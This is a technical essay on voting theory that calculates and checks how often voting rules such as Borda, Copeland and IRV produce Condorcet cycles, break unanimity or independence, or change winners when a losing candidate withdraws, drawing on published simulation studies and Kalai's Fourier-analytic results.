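A cycle does not always prevent a clear winner. Gehrlein (1983), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, distinguishes elections with no Condorcet winner from those with a cycle anywhere in the results. In his example, three voters rank four alternatives ABCD, ACDB and ADBC. A is everyone's first choice and so beats every rival, but B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The cycle does not affect who fills a single post unless A declines it, in which case majority voting identifies no successor.

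With three alternatives and no ties, a cycle includes every alternative, so both definitions of the paradox give the same rate. With four, Harrison-Trainor finds these limiting probabilities under IC:

| Head-to-head results | Probability |
|---|---|
| A complete order | 74.0% |
| One alternative beats the other three, which form a cycle | 8.5% |
| One alternative loses to the other three, which form a cycle | 8.5% |
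| A cycle through all four | 9.0% |

The two middle rows match because reversing every ballot turns one pattern into the other. Majority voting fails to give an ordering in about 26% of elections, but a third of these still have a Condorcet winner. With five alternatives, it fails in 47% of elections, and almost half of these have a Condorcet winner.

This distinction explains an apparent conflict with earlier results. *A mathematical solution for the probability of the paradox of voting* (Niemi and Weisberg, 1968) introduces the paradox as an intransitive social ordering, but illustrates it with a vote that has no Condorcet winner, meaning no alternative has a majority over all the others. Its figures measure how often this happens. Pandit and Cutrone attribute their higher rates for four or more alternatives to cycles among the losers. For four alternatives, such cycles account for 8.5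 of the 9.8 percentage points between their 27.4% and Niemi and Weisberg's 17.5%. The remainder is small enough to come from ties among the 10,000 voters and sampling error.

In small even electorates, the difference can go the other way. If two voters rank ABC and two rank BAC, A and B tie for first place and C comes last, which is a valid ordering with no Condorcet winner. With four voters and three alternatives under IC, majority rule gives an ordering in 69% of elections but a Condorcet winner in only 44%. In *When ties are possible*, Diss, Dougherty and Heckelman (2023) therefore also calculate the probability of a weak Condorcet winner, an alternative that wins or ties every head-to-head contest. With three alternatives, a weak Condorcet winner is missing only when there is a strict cycle, and four voters cannot produce a strict cycle, so they always have at least one weak Condorcet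 winner.

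## How often do simulated elections break unanimity and independence?

Dougherty and Heckelman (2020), in *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions*, estimated how often voting rules violate unanimity, transitivity and IIA in elections with three alternatives. A development script for their study, *devVoteR_Keiths_arrow2_anes.R*, simulates 500,000 elections per setting under IC, IAC or rankings weighted by surveys of American voters. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Finding the Fairest Voting System Using Likelihood Analysis*, tested ten of the same rules and extended the simulations to six alternatives and up to 50,000 voters. Their 2025 version, *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, adds anti-plurality, Nanson and ranked pairs, and covers up to 10,000 voters. Both versions use 10,000 profiles per setting and the 500-draw test for IIA.

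With three alternatives, we can calculate most of these failure rates exactly and see which reported differences come from the voting rules and which come from the test.

### Unanimity

Six rules can break unanimity: plurality, anti-plurality, top-two runoff, IRV, minimax and Nanson. With three alternatives, all six do so only when every ballot is identical. Suppose everyone prefers B to C. Plurality ties them only if neither has a first place, which means that everyone ranks ABC. Nanson eliminates B along with C only if B's Borda score is no higher than average, and this also requires every voter to rank ABC. (Top-two runoff fails on these ballots every time, because Pandit and Cutrone rank the alternatives by first places whenever one of them has an outright majority.)

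Under IC, the first voter can have any ranking and each of the other *n* − 1 voters matches it with probability 1/6, so the failure rate is 6¹⁻ⁿ. Under IAC, the C(*n* + 5, 5) ways to divide *n* ballots among the six rankings are equally likely. Six of them put every ballot on one ranking, so the rate is 6/C(*n* + 5, 5).

For three voters, these formulas give 2.78% under IC and 10.71% under IAC. The simulated rates are 2.65% and 10.92% in the 2025 version, and 2.56% and 11.02% for IRV in the 2023 version. With ten voters under IAC, the formula gives 0.20% and the IRV simulation gives 0.19%.

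Pandit and Cutrone attribute the low rates in larger electorates to the rarity of pairs that all voters rank the same way, but these failures are much rarer than such pairs. With three voters and three alternatives under IC, 19 in 36 elections contain at least one unanimous pair, while one in 36 has identical ballots. With ten voters, about one election in 170 contains a unanimous pair, and about one in ten million has identical ballots.

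Adding alternatives makes the failures more common in small groups. The table gives the simulated percentages for IRV under IC. Plurality and top-two runoff have the same rates.

| Voters | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 6 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.2 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 96.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 17.4 | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
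| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With three voters and six alternatives, at least three alternatives get no first places, and plurality ties them all. If the voters all prefer one of these to another, the tie violates unanimity. When three alternatives are left without first places, the voters agree on the order of at least one pair in 53% of cases. The chance is higher when two voters share a first choice, which leaves four. This explains why the simulated rate reaches about 63% under both models. Such violations are a serious concern for a committee of three choosing among six options, but every simulated rate is below 1% with ten or more voters.

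Minimax violates unanimity less often than plurality once there are four alternatives. With three voters under IAC, the rates are 12.9% for minimax and 21.6% for plurality. If everyone prefers B to C, plurality ties them whenever no voter ranks B first, even if the voters disagree about which alternative is best. Minimax ties them only if everyone also prefers some single alternative to B. For example, if two voters rank the alternatives ABCD and DBCA, plurality ties B and C, but minimax puts B above C.

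### The reported IIA rates

The IIA rates are much higher. The table gives the percentages of IAC elections that failed the existence test in the 2023 version.

| Rule | 3 voters, 3 alternatives | 10 voters, 3 alternatives | 100 voters, 3 alternatives | 100 voters, 4 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, top-two runoff, IRV, minimax | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copeland | 89.1 | 97.8 | 100 | over 99.7 |
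| Dowdall | 89.1 | 91.8 | 96.9 | over 99.7 |
| Coombs | 89.1 | 74.3 | 85.7 | over 99.7 |
| Borda | 89.1 | 74.3 | 84.1 | 99.9 |
| Baldwin | 89.1 | 74.3 | 83.4 | 99.8 |

The 2025 version gives ranked pairs the lowest rate of any rule that returns an ordering, 75.9% with 100 voters and three alternatives.

Plurality, top-two runoff, IRV and minimax violate independence in every election. If every voter moves C to the top without changing how they rank A against B, all four rules tie A and B. But if every voter moves C to the bottom instead, the rules rank the majority's choice between A and B higher. Nanson fails in every election for the same reason, and so does anti-plurality, except that its tie occurs when C moves to the bottom. When voters split evenly between A and B, other positions for C break the tie.

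Dougherty and Heckelman's programmer wrote in a comment in *devVoteR_Keiths_arrow2_anes.R*, "I'm pretty sure plurality will violate IIA for all preference profiles", and added that the procedure may not capture this.

### The two-thirds threshold

Borda passes the existence test only when all three pairs have majorities of more than two-thirds, because where a voter ranks C can double that voter's effect on the score gap between A and B. If *j* voters prefer A to B and *k* prefer B to A, A's lead over B can range from *j* − 2*k* to 2*j* − *k*, depending on where voters rank C.

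Diss and Gori (2020), in *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences*, prove a general version for every rule that gives points by position. Let G be the gap in points between first and last place, and g the smallest gap between neighbouring places. The rule is certain to follow a majority only if that majority exceeds G/(G + g) of the voters. With three alternatives, this threshold is two-thirds for Borda (G = 2, g = 1) and four-fifths for Dowdall (G = 2/3, g = 1/6). Plurality gives second and third place the same points, so g is zero and no majority is large enough. They also show that no positional rule has a lower threshold than Borda.

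Coombs, Baldwin and ranked pairs do not add up points in a single round, but they have the same two-thirds threshold as Borda. Take 100 voters, 60 of whom prefer A to B, and two ways for them to rank C:

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 60 ABC, 40 BAC | 30 ABC, 30 CAB, 40 BCA |
| Borda points for A, B, C | 160, 140, 0 | 90, 110, 100 |
| Last places for A, B, C | 0, 0, 100 | 40, 30, 30 |
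| A against B | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 70–30 |
| C against A | 0–100 | 70–30 |

All four rules put A above B in profile 1 and B above A in profile 2. In profile 2, Borda gives B more points than A, Baldwin eliminates A for having the lowest score, and Coombs eliminates A for having the most last places. The majority preferences form a cycle, and ranked pairs discards its weakest result, A's win over B. The same pattern works for any majority below two-thirds if the majority is split as evenly as possible between ABC and CAB and everyone in the minority ranks BCA.

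If the majority for A over B is larger than two-thirds, none of the four can put B level with A or above it:

- Under Borda, A always scores more points than B.
- Under Baldwin, A therefore cannot go out before B or in the same round. If C goes out first, A beats B head to head.
- Under Coombs, fewer than a third of voters can put A last. The others all put B or C last, so one of those two has more last places than A and A cannot go out first. Again, A beats B if C goes out first.
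- Under ranked pairs, A's win over B would have to be the weakest result in a cycle, but majorities above two-thirds cannot form a cycle.

At exactly two-thirds, the outcome depends on how the rule handles ties. Borda can tie A and B, which counts as a failure, and ranked pairs needs a way to choose which of three equal majorities to discard.

### Exact failure rates

With ten voters, a pair is safe if at least seven agree on its order. Of the 3,003 possible sets of ballot counts, 750 meet this condition for all three pairs, so the exact failure rate under IAC is 75.0%. The simulation gives 74.3% for Borda, Coombs and Baldwin.

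For large electorates, the exact rate follows from the known rate of majority cycles. Suppose the majority order is ABC and the minority on every pair must be smaller than some share *m* of the electorate. This limits the shares of the five rankings other than ABC. Halving *m* halves every permitted share, so the chance of meeting the limits falls by a factor of 2⁵. The chance is therefore a constant times *m*⁵. When *m* is one half, the condition requires only that the majority results form an ordering. This has probability 15/16 because the limiting cycle rate under IAC is 1/16, so the constant is 30.

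Setting *m* to one third gives a passing rate of 30/243, or 10/81, so the limiting failure rate for Borda, Coombs, Baldwin and ranked pairs is 71/81, or 87.7%. Setting *m* to one fifth gives a limiting failure rate of 99.0% for Dowdall.

The exact rate for the rules with a two-thirds threshold agrees with the simulated rate in small electorates but exceeds it in larger ones. All figures are percentages and assume IAC with three alternatives.

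| Voters | Exact rate | Borda, simulated | Coombs, simulated | Baldwin, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| 4 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| 30 | 87.7 | 84.5 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| 100 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| 1,000 | 87.5 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

The fall between three and four voters comes from rounding. A two-to-one majority is exactly two-thirds and therefore not safe, whereas three-to-one is.

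With 1,000 voters, the exact and simulated Borda rates differ by nearly four percentage points. Sampling error from 10,000 elections is only about a third of a percentage point, too small to explain the gap.

### What the 500 draws miss

The simulated rates are too low because the 500 draws often include no profile that changes the result. Pandit and Cutrone chose that number partly to limit computing time. The search misses more failures for some rules than for others, which distorts comparisons between them.

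In a simple model, a majority of a large electorate prefers A to B. Each draw divides A's supporters among their three possible rankings, and B's supporters among theirs, with every division equally likely, as under IAC. We can then calculate how often a draw puts B above A, and how often none of 500 draws does.

| Majority for A | Borda: chance per draw | Borda: missed by all 500 | Ranked pairs: chance per draw | Ranked pairs: missed by all 500 |
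|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.1% | 0% | 0.46% | 10% |
| 62% | 1.9% | 0% | 0.12% | 56% |
| 64% | 0.40% | 14% | 0.013% | 94% |
| 65% | 0.10% | 60% | 0.002% | 99% |

Borda's reversals are easier to find because they only require enough voters on one side to move C between A and B on their ballots. Ranked pairs reverses A's win over B only if there is a cycle in which both other results are stronger than that win. At a majority of 65%, a search would need about 150,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding such a profile.

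Averaged over all large IAC elections, these misses would lower the measured failure rate from 87.7% to about 84% for Borda and about 76% for ranked pairs, close to the reported 84.1% and 75.9%. Ranked pairs therefore appears to fail less often than Borda because the search misses more of its failures. With 100 voters, where no majority can be exactly two-thirds, both rules have an exact failure rate of 86.4%.

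The differences between Borda, Coombs and Baldwin have the same cause. In the 2023 version, Pandit and Cutrone concluded that Baldwin was the best of the rules that always return an ordering, but its failures are only harder to find with random draws. Checking one well-chosen alternative profile for each pair, such as profile 2 above, would remove this error without random search.

Tie-breaking affects the result for ranked pairs with three voters, where every two-to-one majority is exactly two-thirds. The reported failure rates are 50.3% under IAC and 58.4% under IC. Breaking ties in a fixed order would give exact rates of 50% and 58.3%. Pandit and Cutrone state that the program broke ties at random, but then any two-to-one result could be reversed and the rates would be 89.3% and 97.2%. The published figures suggest that the program used a fixed order.

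### Why the rates approach 100%

Under IC, Borda's simulated violation rate is 94.8% with 10 voters, 99.97% with 30 and 100% with 100. The rate rises because an election passes only if all three pairs have a majority of more than two-thirds, and such majorities become rarer as the electorate grows. A given pair has one in about 4% of elections with 30 voters and in fewer than one in a thousand with 100.

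Adding a fourth alternative has a similar effect under IAC. Diss and Gori show that Borda's threshold with *n* alternatives is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it rises from two-thirds to three-quarters. Majorities also become smaller, because IAC now spreads the voters over 24 rankings instead of six. In a large electorate, a given pair has a majority of more than three-quarters in only about 0.9% of elections, and six pairs must exceed that threshold instead of three.

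A more realistic electorate would not necessarily do better. *devVoteR_Keiths_arrow2_anes.R* gives the share of American survey respondents with each ranking of a Democrat, a Republican and an independent in 1968, 1992 and 2000. From these shares, the majority preferring one major-party candidate to the other is 52%, 60% and 53%. Because all three majorities are below two-thirds, a large electorate with any of these distributions fails the existence test under every rule discussed here except pairwise majority. A large electorate also fails under those rules in any other close contest between two main candidates, however little support the third has.

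The existence test counts changes that could happen, including very unlikely ones. Diss and Gori measured the share of simulated elections in which a rule's ranking agrees with the voters' majorities. With 51 voters and three alternatives under IAC, Borda's ranking agreed with every majority in 75.5% of elections, with every majority of at least 30 votes in 97.2%, and with every majority of at least 33 in 99.95%. Borda fails the existence test for a majority of 33 out of 51 because that is below two-thirds, but it almost never overrules a majority of that size.

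### The dispute over Copeland and Coombs

Under IAC, Pandit and Cutrone's IIA rates for Copeland and Coombs are about 20 percentage points higher than Dougherty and Heckelman's. The exact rate for Coombs with 100 voters is 86.4%, close to Pandit and Cutrone's 85.7%.

The earlier study concluded that Copeland cannot violate IIA when a majority of voters have identical rankings, but Pandit and Cutrone disproved this with a three-voter example. When the number of voters is odd, a violation is possible even if only one voter disagrees with the rest about the order of two alternatives. Suppose four of five voters prefer A to B. If two of them rank ABC, two rank CAB and the fifth voter ranks BCA, A beats B by four to one, while B beats C and C beats A by three to two. All three alternatives then tie under Copeland, but if every voter moves C to last place, A finishes above B. Copeland therefore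 passes only when all the ballots are identical.

With an even number of voters, a cycle needs at least two dissenters on each pair, so Copeland can tolerate one dissenter. This resolves a second disagreement, about whether Copeland violates IIA more often with an even number of voters than with the odd numbers on either side. Dougherty and Heckelman reported that it does, because ties are more common. Pandit and Cutrone found the opposite, and the exact rates under IC support their finding: 97.2% for three voters, 73.6% for four and 99.9% for five.

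The earlier study reported a violation rate of 88.9% for four voters. Pandit and Cutrone got 73.7% when they reprogrammed its algorithm, and they suspect an error in the original Copeland code. With 30 voters under IAC, the earlier study reported 78.5%, the reprogrammed algorithm gives 72%, and Pandit and Cutrone's own test gives 99.8%. The exact rate is 99.98%. The earlier study's 78.5% therefore seems to result from both a coding error that raised the rate and a search that missed many violations.

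### Joint violation rates

The joint violation rate counts elections in which a rule fails at least one of transitivity, unanimity and IIA. These are Pandit and Cutrone's figures for 100 voters and three alternatives under IAC:

| Rule | Joint violation rate |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | 7.2% |
| Ranked pairs | 75.7% |
| Baldwin | 82.9% |
| Borda | 83.9% |
| Coombs | 85.5% |
| Dowdall | 96.8% |
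| Copeland | 99.98% |
| Plurality, top-two runoff, IRV, minimax | 100% |

For every rule except pairwise majority, the joint rate is almost the same as the IIA rate. Including unanimity doesn't change the joint rate, because the rules that can break unanimity already fail IIA in every election. The errors of the 500-draw search also affect the joint rates for ranked pairs, Baldwin, Borda and Coombs, which should all be 86.4%.

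The 2025 version gives Copeland a joint rate of 85.50% in its summary table but 99.98% in its detailed results. The summary figure is the same as the one for Coombs, so it is probably a copying error. The exact rate is within 0.0001 percentage points of 100%.

Both studies find that pairwise majority has the lowest joint rate, and Pandit and Cutrone call it the fairest rule. But the comparison uses two standards. Pairwise majority fails only when the election produces a cycle or an inconsistent tie. Borda fails if the result between some two candidates could change without any voter changing how they rank those two, even if the ranking in the actual election is unobjectionable.

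If we tested transitivity the way we test IIA, by asking whether another profile with the same votes on some pair would produce a cycle, pairwise majority would fail in nearly every large election. This is because, with an odd number of voters, a cycle is possible even if only one voter disagrees with the rest about a pair.

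## How often does removing a losing candidate change the winner in simulations?

Copeland fails the existence test in almost every large election, and Borda fails it somewhat less often. But Copeland does much better than Borda on the removal test, which recounts the same ballots without a losing candidate.

### The agenda contraction paradox

In *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016) study the "agenda contraction paradox", which occurs when removing one or more losing candidates changes the set of winners. Their framework allows ties, so the paradox occurs, for example, if A wins alone but would tie with B if C withdrew.

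The simulations compare Borda with Copeland, minimax, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule. The last four are Condorcet rules, which always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Young's rule elects the alternative that needs the fewest ballots removed to become the Condorcet winner. Dodgson's rule elects the one that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives on the ballots.

If there is a Condorcet winner, these four rules cannot fail. Deleting a loser leaves the head-to-head results between the others as they were, so the Condorcet winner still beats everyone who remains. Borda scores can change, as in this five-voter election:

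| | All four stand | D withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 3 ADBC, 2 BCAD | 3 ABC, 2 BCA |
| Borda points | A 11, B 9, D 6, C 4 | B 7, A 6, C 2 |
| Borda winner | A | B |
| Condorcet winner | A | A |

A wins the Borda count but would lose if D withdrew, even though every voter ranks D below A. Three voters rank D between A and B, which doubles A's lead over B on those ballots.

Without a Condorcet winner, a rule can pass the test only if it produces a tie. Any sole winner A would lose to or tie with some rival B head-to-head. All five rules use majority vote when two alternatives remain, so removing every alternative except A and B would make B win or tie.

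### Exact counts

Four alternatives can be ranked in 24 ways, so under IAC an election is a list of 24 whole numbers, the number of voters with each ranking, that add up to the total number of voters, *n*. Brandt and colleagues treat each list as a point in 24-dimensional space. A condition such as "A beats B" is a linear inequality, and several of these enclose a region with flat sides, called a polytope. The probability of a paradox is the number of whole-number points in the regions where it occurs, divided by the number of possible lists, C(*n* + 23, 23).

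These regions keep their shape and grow in proportion to *n*. The French mathematician Eugène Ehrhart showed in 1962 that the number of points in such a region follows a polynomial in *n*, or one of several polynomials, depending on the remainder when *n* is divided by some fixed number. This is why the formula for majority cycles among three alternatives applies only to electorates with an odd number of voters. The leading coefficient is enough to find the probability in very large electorates.

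With four alternatives, minimax's failure rate approaches 331/2048, or about 16%, as the number of voters grows. Exact ties are negligible in a large electorate, so minimax picks a single winner and fails whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Therefore, about 16% of large elections under the impartial anonymous culture (IAC) model have no Condorcet winner.

### Rates by rule, number of alternatives and parity

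For other settings, Brandt and colleagues simulated 100,000 or a million elections each. These are their failure rates under IAC:

| Rule | 4 alternatives, 1,000 voters | Highest rate with 4 alternatives and up to 1,000 voters | Highest rate with up to 10 alternatives and 50 or 51 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 33% | 56% | 84% |
| Copeland | 9% | 56% | 63% |
| Minimax, Young, Dodgson | 16% | 21% | 59% |

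(The figures for 1,000 voters vary slightly within the paper, which also gives 34% for Borda and 8% for Copeland.)

Copeland's failure rate in large electorates is about half that of minimax because Copeland ties more often. If there are no tied pairs, four alternatives can lack a Condorcet winner in two ways. In the first, A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D. Under Copeland, they tie with two points each, and they still tie if D withdraws. In the second, a cycle runs through all four alternatives. Two of them tie for first under Copeland with two points each, but one beats the other, so removing the two losing alternatives breaks the tie and Copeland fails. Minimax fails in both cases, each of which occurs in about 8% of large IAC elections.

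Copeland does worse when the number of voters is even. With six alternatives, it fails in 44% of elections with 50 voters but only 26% with 51. When two candidates tie head to head, Copeland can elect a sole winner who is not a Condorcet winner. In the earlier four-voter example (two ABC, one BCA and one CAB), A and C tie head to head, and A wins with 1½ points to 1 for B and ½ for C. If B withdrew, A would share first place with C. This effect explains why Copeland's highest failure rate with four alternatives is as high as Borda's.

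Brandt and colleagues also measured how often a rule elects a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other one head to head. If a Condorcet loser is the sole winner, it would lose if all but one of its rivals withdrew. Minimax can elect one when there are four or more alternatives, but under IAC the rate peaks at 2.2% with three voters and falls to 0.06% in large electorates. The rate for Dodgson's rule never exceeded about 0.01%. So in nearly all cases where removing a losing candidate changes the winner under these rules, the original winner beats at least one rival head to head.

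### Why Borda and Copeland change places

In IAC elections with three alternatives and 10,000 voters, the existence test of Pandit and Cutrone gives Copeland a failure rate of 99.98% and Borda 84.12%. Two five-voter elections show how the removal test can favour the opposite rule:

| | 3 ABC, 2 BCA | 4 ABC, 1 BCA |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | B | A |
| Copeland winner | A | A |
| Borda, existence test | fails | passes |
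| Copeland, existence test | fails | fails |
| Borda, removal test | fails | passes |
| Copeland, removal test | passes | passes |

In the second election, every majority exceeds two-thirds, so Borda passes the existence test. Copeland fails it because a cycle would tie A with B if two of the ABC voters switched to CAB. The actual election has no cycle. A beats both rivals, and would still beat the other if either withdrew.

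The first election is the earlier example in which C is a spoiler under Borda. A beats both rivals there too, so Copeland elects A. Copeland uses only head-to-head results, and deleting a candidate does not change the results between the remaining candidates. Borda's result depends on how many candidates each voter ranks between A and B, which a deletion can change.

The main figures for the two tests come from elections with different numbers of alternatives. With four, both rules fail the existence test almost every time, so it hardly distinguishes them. With three, we can calculate the removal rates for large electorates. A sole winner still wins whichever loser is removed only if it is the Condorcet winner. Plassmann and Tideman (2013), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, cite a calculation by Gehrlein and Lepelley that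 Borda fails to elect 8.9% of Condorcet winners under IAC. Since 6.25% of elections have no Condorcet winner, Borda's removal rate is 6.25% + 93.75% × 8.9%, or 14.6%.

With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, Copeland never fails the removal test as Brandt and colleagues define it, because it either elects the Condorcet winner or, when there is a cycle, ties all three alternatives and leaves no loser to remove.

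| Test under IAC | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, 3 alternatives, 10,000 voters | 99.98% | 84.12% |
| Removal, 3 alternatives, large odd electorate | 0% | 14.6% |
| Existence, 4 alternatives, 10,000 voters | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| Removal, 4 alternatives, 1,000 voters | 9% | 33% |

Copeland's low removal rates depend partly on accepting ties as results. An election for a single post has to break ties, and when there is no Condorcet winner, the candidate chosen would lose head-to-head to at least one rival. If we count those cases as failures, Copeland's rate in large electorates rises to 6.25% with three alternatives and about 16% with four, the same as for minimax. Borda still fails about twice as often, so accepting ties explains only part of the reversal.

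### Other models and recorded preferences

Brandt and colleagues repeated the four-alternative simulations under four other models. IC gave slightly higher rates than IAC. Voters are more alike in a version of the urn model that adds ten copies of each ranking drawn. Under that model, the rates with 1,000 voters range from 4% to 23% depending on the rule. In a Mallows model where each swap away from the reference ranking multiplies a ballot's probability by 0.8, failures disappear as the electorate grows.

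In a two-dimensional spatial model, failures also disappear for the Condorcet rules, but Borda's rate never falls below 20%. Brandt and colleagues suspect that Borda often fails to elect the Condorcet winner in this model, though they leave the question open. Borda can also fail when it does elect the Condorcet winner, as in the earlier example, where that candidate would lose if D withdrew.

They also applied the rules to 314 sets of strict rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Borda failed 17 times (5.4%), Copeland three times, and minimax, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule once each. Copeland did worse than minimax here, the opposite of the result for large simulated electorates, but a difference of two elections is too small to rank them.

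A much larger test used about 11 million four-alternative elections that Nicholas Mattei and colleagues had built from film ratings released for the Netflix Prize. Each had at least 350 voters. Only 54,650 of these elections, about 0.5%, had no Condorcet winner, and the researchers ran the rules on those:

| Rule | Failures among the 54,650 | Share of all 11 million |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 4,400 | 0.04% |
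| Minimax, Young, Dodgson | 18,470 | 0.17% |
| Borda | 54,620 | at least 0.5% |

When a Condorcet winner exists, removing a losing candidate cannot change the winner under the Condorcet rules, so their shares include every failure. Borda can fail in those elections too, so its share is a minimum.

Minimax passed in about two-thirds of the 54,650 elections, and it could pass in those only by declaring a tie. In most of them, two films probably tied head to head and each beat the other two. Under Borda, one of the tied films would usually win alone, and deleting the other two films would turn that win into a tie. In many of Borda's recorded failures, deletion may therefore have added a second winner without displacing the first.

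### Three-candidate elections fitted to real data

Plassmann and Tideman tried to estimate rates for real elections by fitting a spatial model to observed rankings. In the model, the three candidates' positions define a plane, and voters' positions form a bell-shaped cloud on it. The lines halfway between each pair of candidates divide the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking. The share of the cloud in a sector is the expected share of voters with that ranking. The researchers set the parameters to reproduce the variation in recorded rankings, then simulated a million elections for each of 16 electorate sizes.

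They compare fourteen rules, two of which have not appeared so far. Bucklin adds second places to first places if nobody has a majority of first places. Estimated Centrality uses the ballots to estimate which ranking the voters at the centre of the cloud hold. Seven of the rules are Condorcet rules, including Copeland, Black's method, Nanson and the Kemeny rule. With three candidates, the Kemeny rule elects the same winner as minimax and ranked pairs.

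The table gives the percentage of elections in which a loser's withdrawal would cost the winner sole victory.

| Rule | 10 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-plurality | 39.17 | 26.66 | 16.23 | 13.82 |
| Bucklin | 28.68 | 10.65 | 11.55 | 10.90 |
| Plurality | 27.06 | 12.66 | 6.89 | 4.56 |
| Borda | 25.37 | 8.96 | 4.36 | 2.66 |
| Estimated Centrality | 24.60 | 5.70 | 3.42 | 1.64 |
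| IRV | 25.04 | 4.26 | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| Coombs | 24.60 | 3.42 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| All seven Condorcet rules | 24.60 | 2.79 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Each rate combines elections that have no Condorcet winner with elections where the rule fails to elect the one that exists. With 11 voters, 2.79% of elections have no Condorcet winner. Borda fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner in another 6.17%, for a total of 8.96%, and IRV in another 1.47%, for a total of 4.26%. The Condorcet rules always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they all have the same rate. With ten voters, nearly a quarter of elections have no Condorcet winner, mostly because of ties between pairs of candidates, and this hides most of the differences between rules.

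Removing a losing candidate changes the winner as often under Copeland's rule as under the other Condorcet rules, because Plassmann and Tideman break ties at random before they remove anyone. With a million voters, ties almost disappear under the other thirteen rules, but Copeland's rule still ties whenever there is a cycle, which happens in about one election in 1,100.

IRV also does worse than Borda on the existence test but better on the removal test. IRV fails the existence test in every election, but in the largest fitted electorates its removal rate is about one-seventh of Borda's. Plurality also fails the existence test in every election, and its removal rate is nearly twelve times IRV's.

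The fitted rates are far below those under IAC. In large electorates, Borda's rate is 2.7%, compared with 14.6% under IAC, and the rate of majority cycles is 0.09%, compared with 6.25%. The order of the rules is more stable. Plassmann and Tideman compare their results with those of Samuel Merrill, who used IC and 25 voters. In both studies, Coombs passed over the Condorcet winner least often, followed by Borda and then plurality, although Merrill's rates were higher.

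These estimates depend on how well the model represents elections other than those it was fitted to. The model assumes that every voter ranks all three candidates and that the pattern of opinion does not vary with the number of voters. Plassmann and Tideman have not fitted it to elections with more than three candidates.

Calia and Sivek's spatial simulations record how often two rules choose different winners. They do not remove any candidates, but their results give a lower bound on how often removing losing candidates would change the winner under plurality and IRV. When either rule elects someone other than the Condorcet winner, the Condorcet winner would win if all the other losing candidates withdrew. In two dimensions with 10,000 voters, plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner in about 20% of elections with four candidates and 37% with six. The figures for IRV are 6% and 16%.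 All four rates are lower in three dimensions, where IRV's fall to 3% and 9%.

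## Can a better rule make the failures rare?

Whether a better rule can make the failures rare depends on how voters' preferences are distributed. If every ranking is equally likely, a rule that satisfies IIA and almost never produces a cycle must be close to a dictatorship or largely ignore the voters. If preferences have enough structure, pairwise majority itself produces few cycles or none.

### Rare failures under random preferences

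Arrow's theorem alone gives only a very weak lower bound on the failure rate. With three alternatives and n voters, a rule that satisfies IIA and unanimity and has no dictator must have a failure rate of at least 6⁻ⁿ under IC. For a hundred voters, this bound is less than one in 10⁷⁷.

Some rules fail very rarely. Suppose a rule for nine voters ranks A above B unless all nine prefer B, ranks A above C unless all nine prefer C, and decides between B and C by majority. It satisfies IIA and unanimity and has no dictator, but it can produce a cycle. For example, if five voters rank CBA and four rank BAC, B beats A unanimously, A beats C because four voters prefer A, and C beats B by five to four. A cycle requires a unanimous vote against A, so under IC it occurs in only about one election in 1,900, compared with one in 13 for pairwise majority. The drawback is that A finishes first in 99.6% of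 elections, almost regardless of what the voters want.

The mathematician Gil Kalai asked in 2002 whether every rule that rarely fails has a defect of this kind. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, states the question precisely: for every ε > 0, is there a δ > 0 such that every IIA rule for three alternatives with a failure rate of at most δ is within ε of a dictatorship or of a rule that breaks unanimity? The distance between two rules is the share of profiles for which their results differ. The question is hard because δ must not depend on the number of voters.

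In *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (2002), Kalai derived a formula for the probability of an orderly result. With it he answered the question for balanced rules, which are equally likely under IC to rank either member of a pair above the other. Mossel reproduces the argument, which is easiest to follow when one balanced function *f* decides all three pairs. As in the short proof of Arrow's theorem, each voter's preference on a pair is a sign, +1 or −1, and so is the social result. Any such function is a sum of products of the voters' signs. Majority rule among three voters, for example, is

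½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The squared coefficients always add up to 1. Here each is ¼, so the single-voter terms account for three-quarters of the total and the three-voter term accounts for the remaining quarter.

As in the derivation of the 8.8% limit, the probability of a cycle is (1 + 3E)/4, where E is the average product of the results for two of the pairs. For a single voter's signs, this average is −1/3, so a term with *d* voters contributes its squared coefficient times (−1/3)ᵈ to E. A dictator's function has only one term, with one voter, so E is −1/3 and cycles never occur. Terms with several voters raise E above −1/3. If they make up a share *s* of the sum of squared coefficients, the probability of a cycle is at least 2*s*/9. For three-voter majority, *s* is ¼, so this bound is 5.56%, exactly the rate that counting gives. A balanced rule with very few cycles must therefore have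 *s* near zero, and a theorem by Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor implies that such a function nearly always copies or reverses one voter's preference.

### Mossel's theorem and its constants

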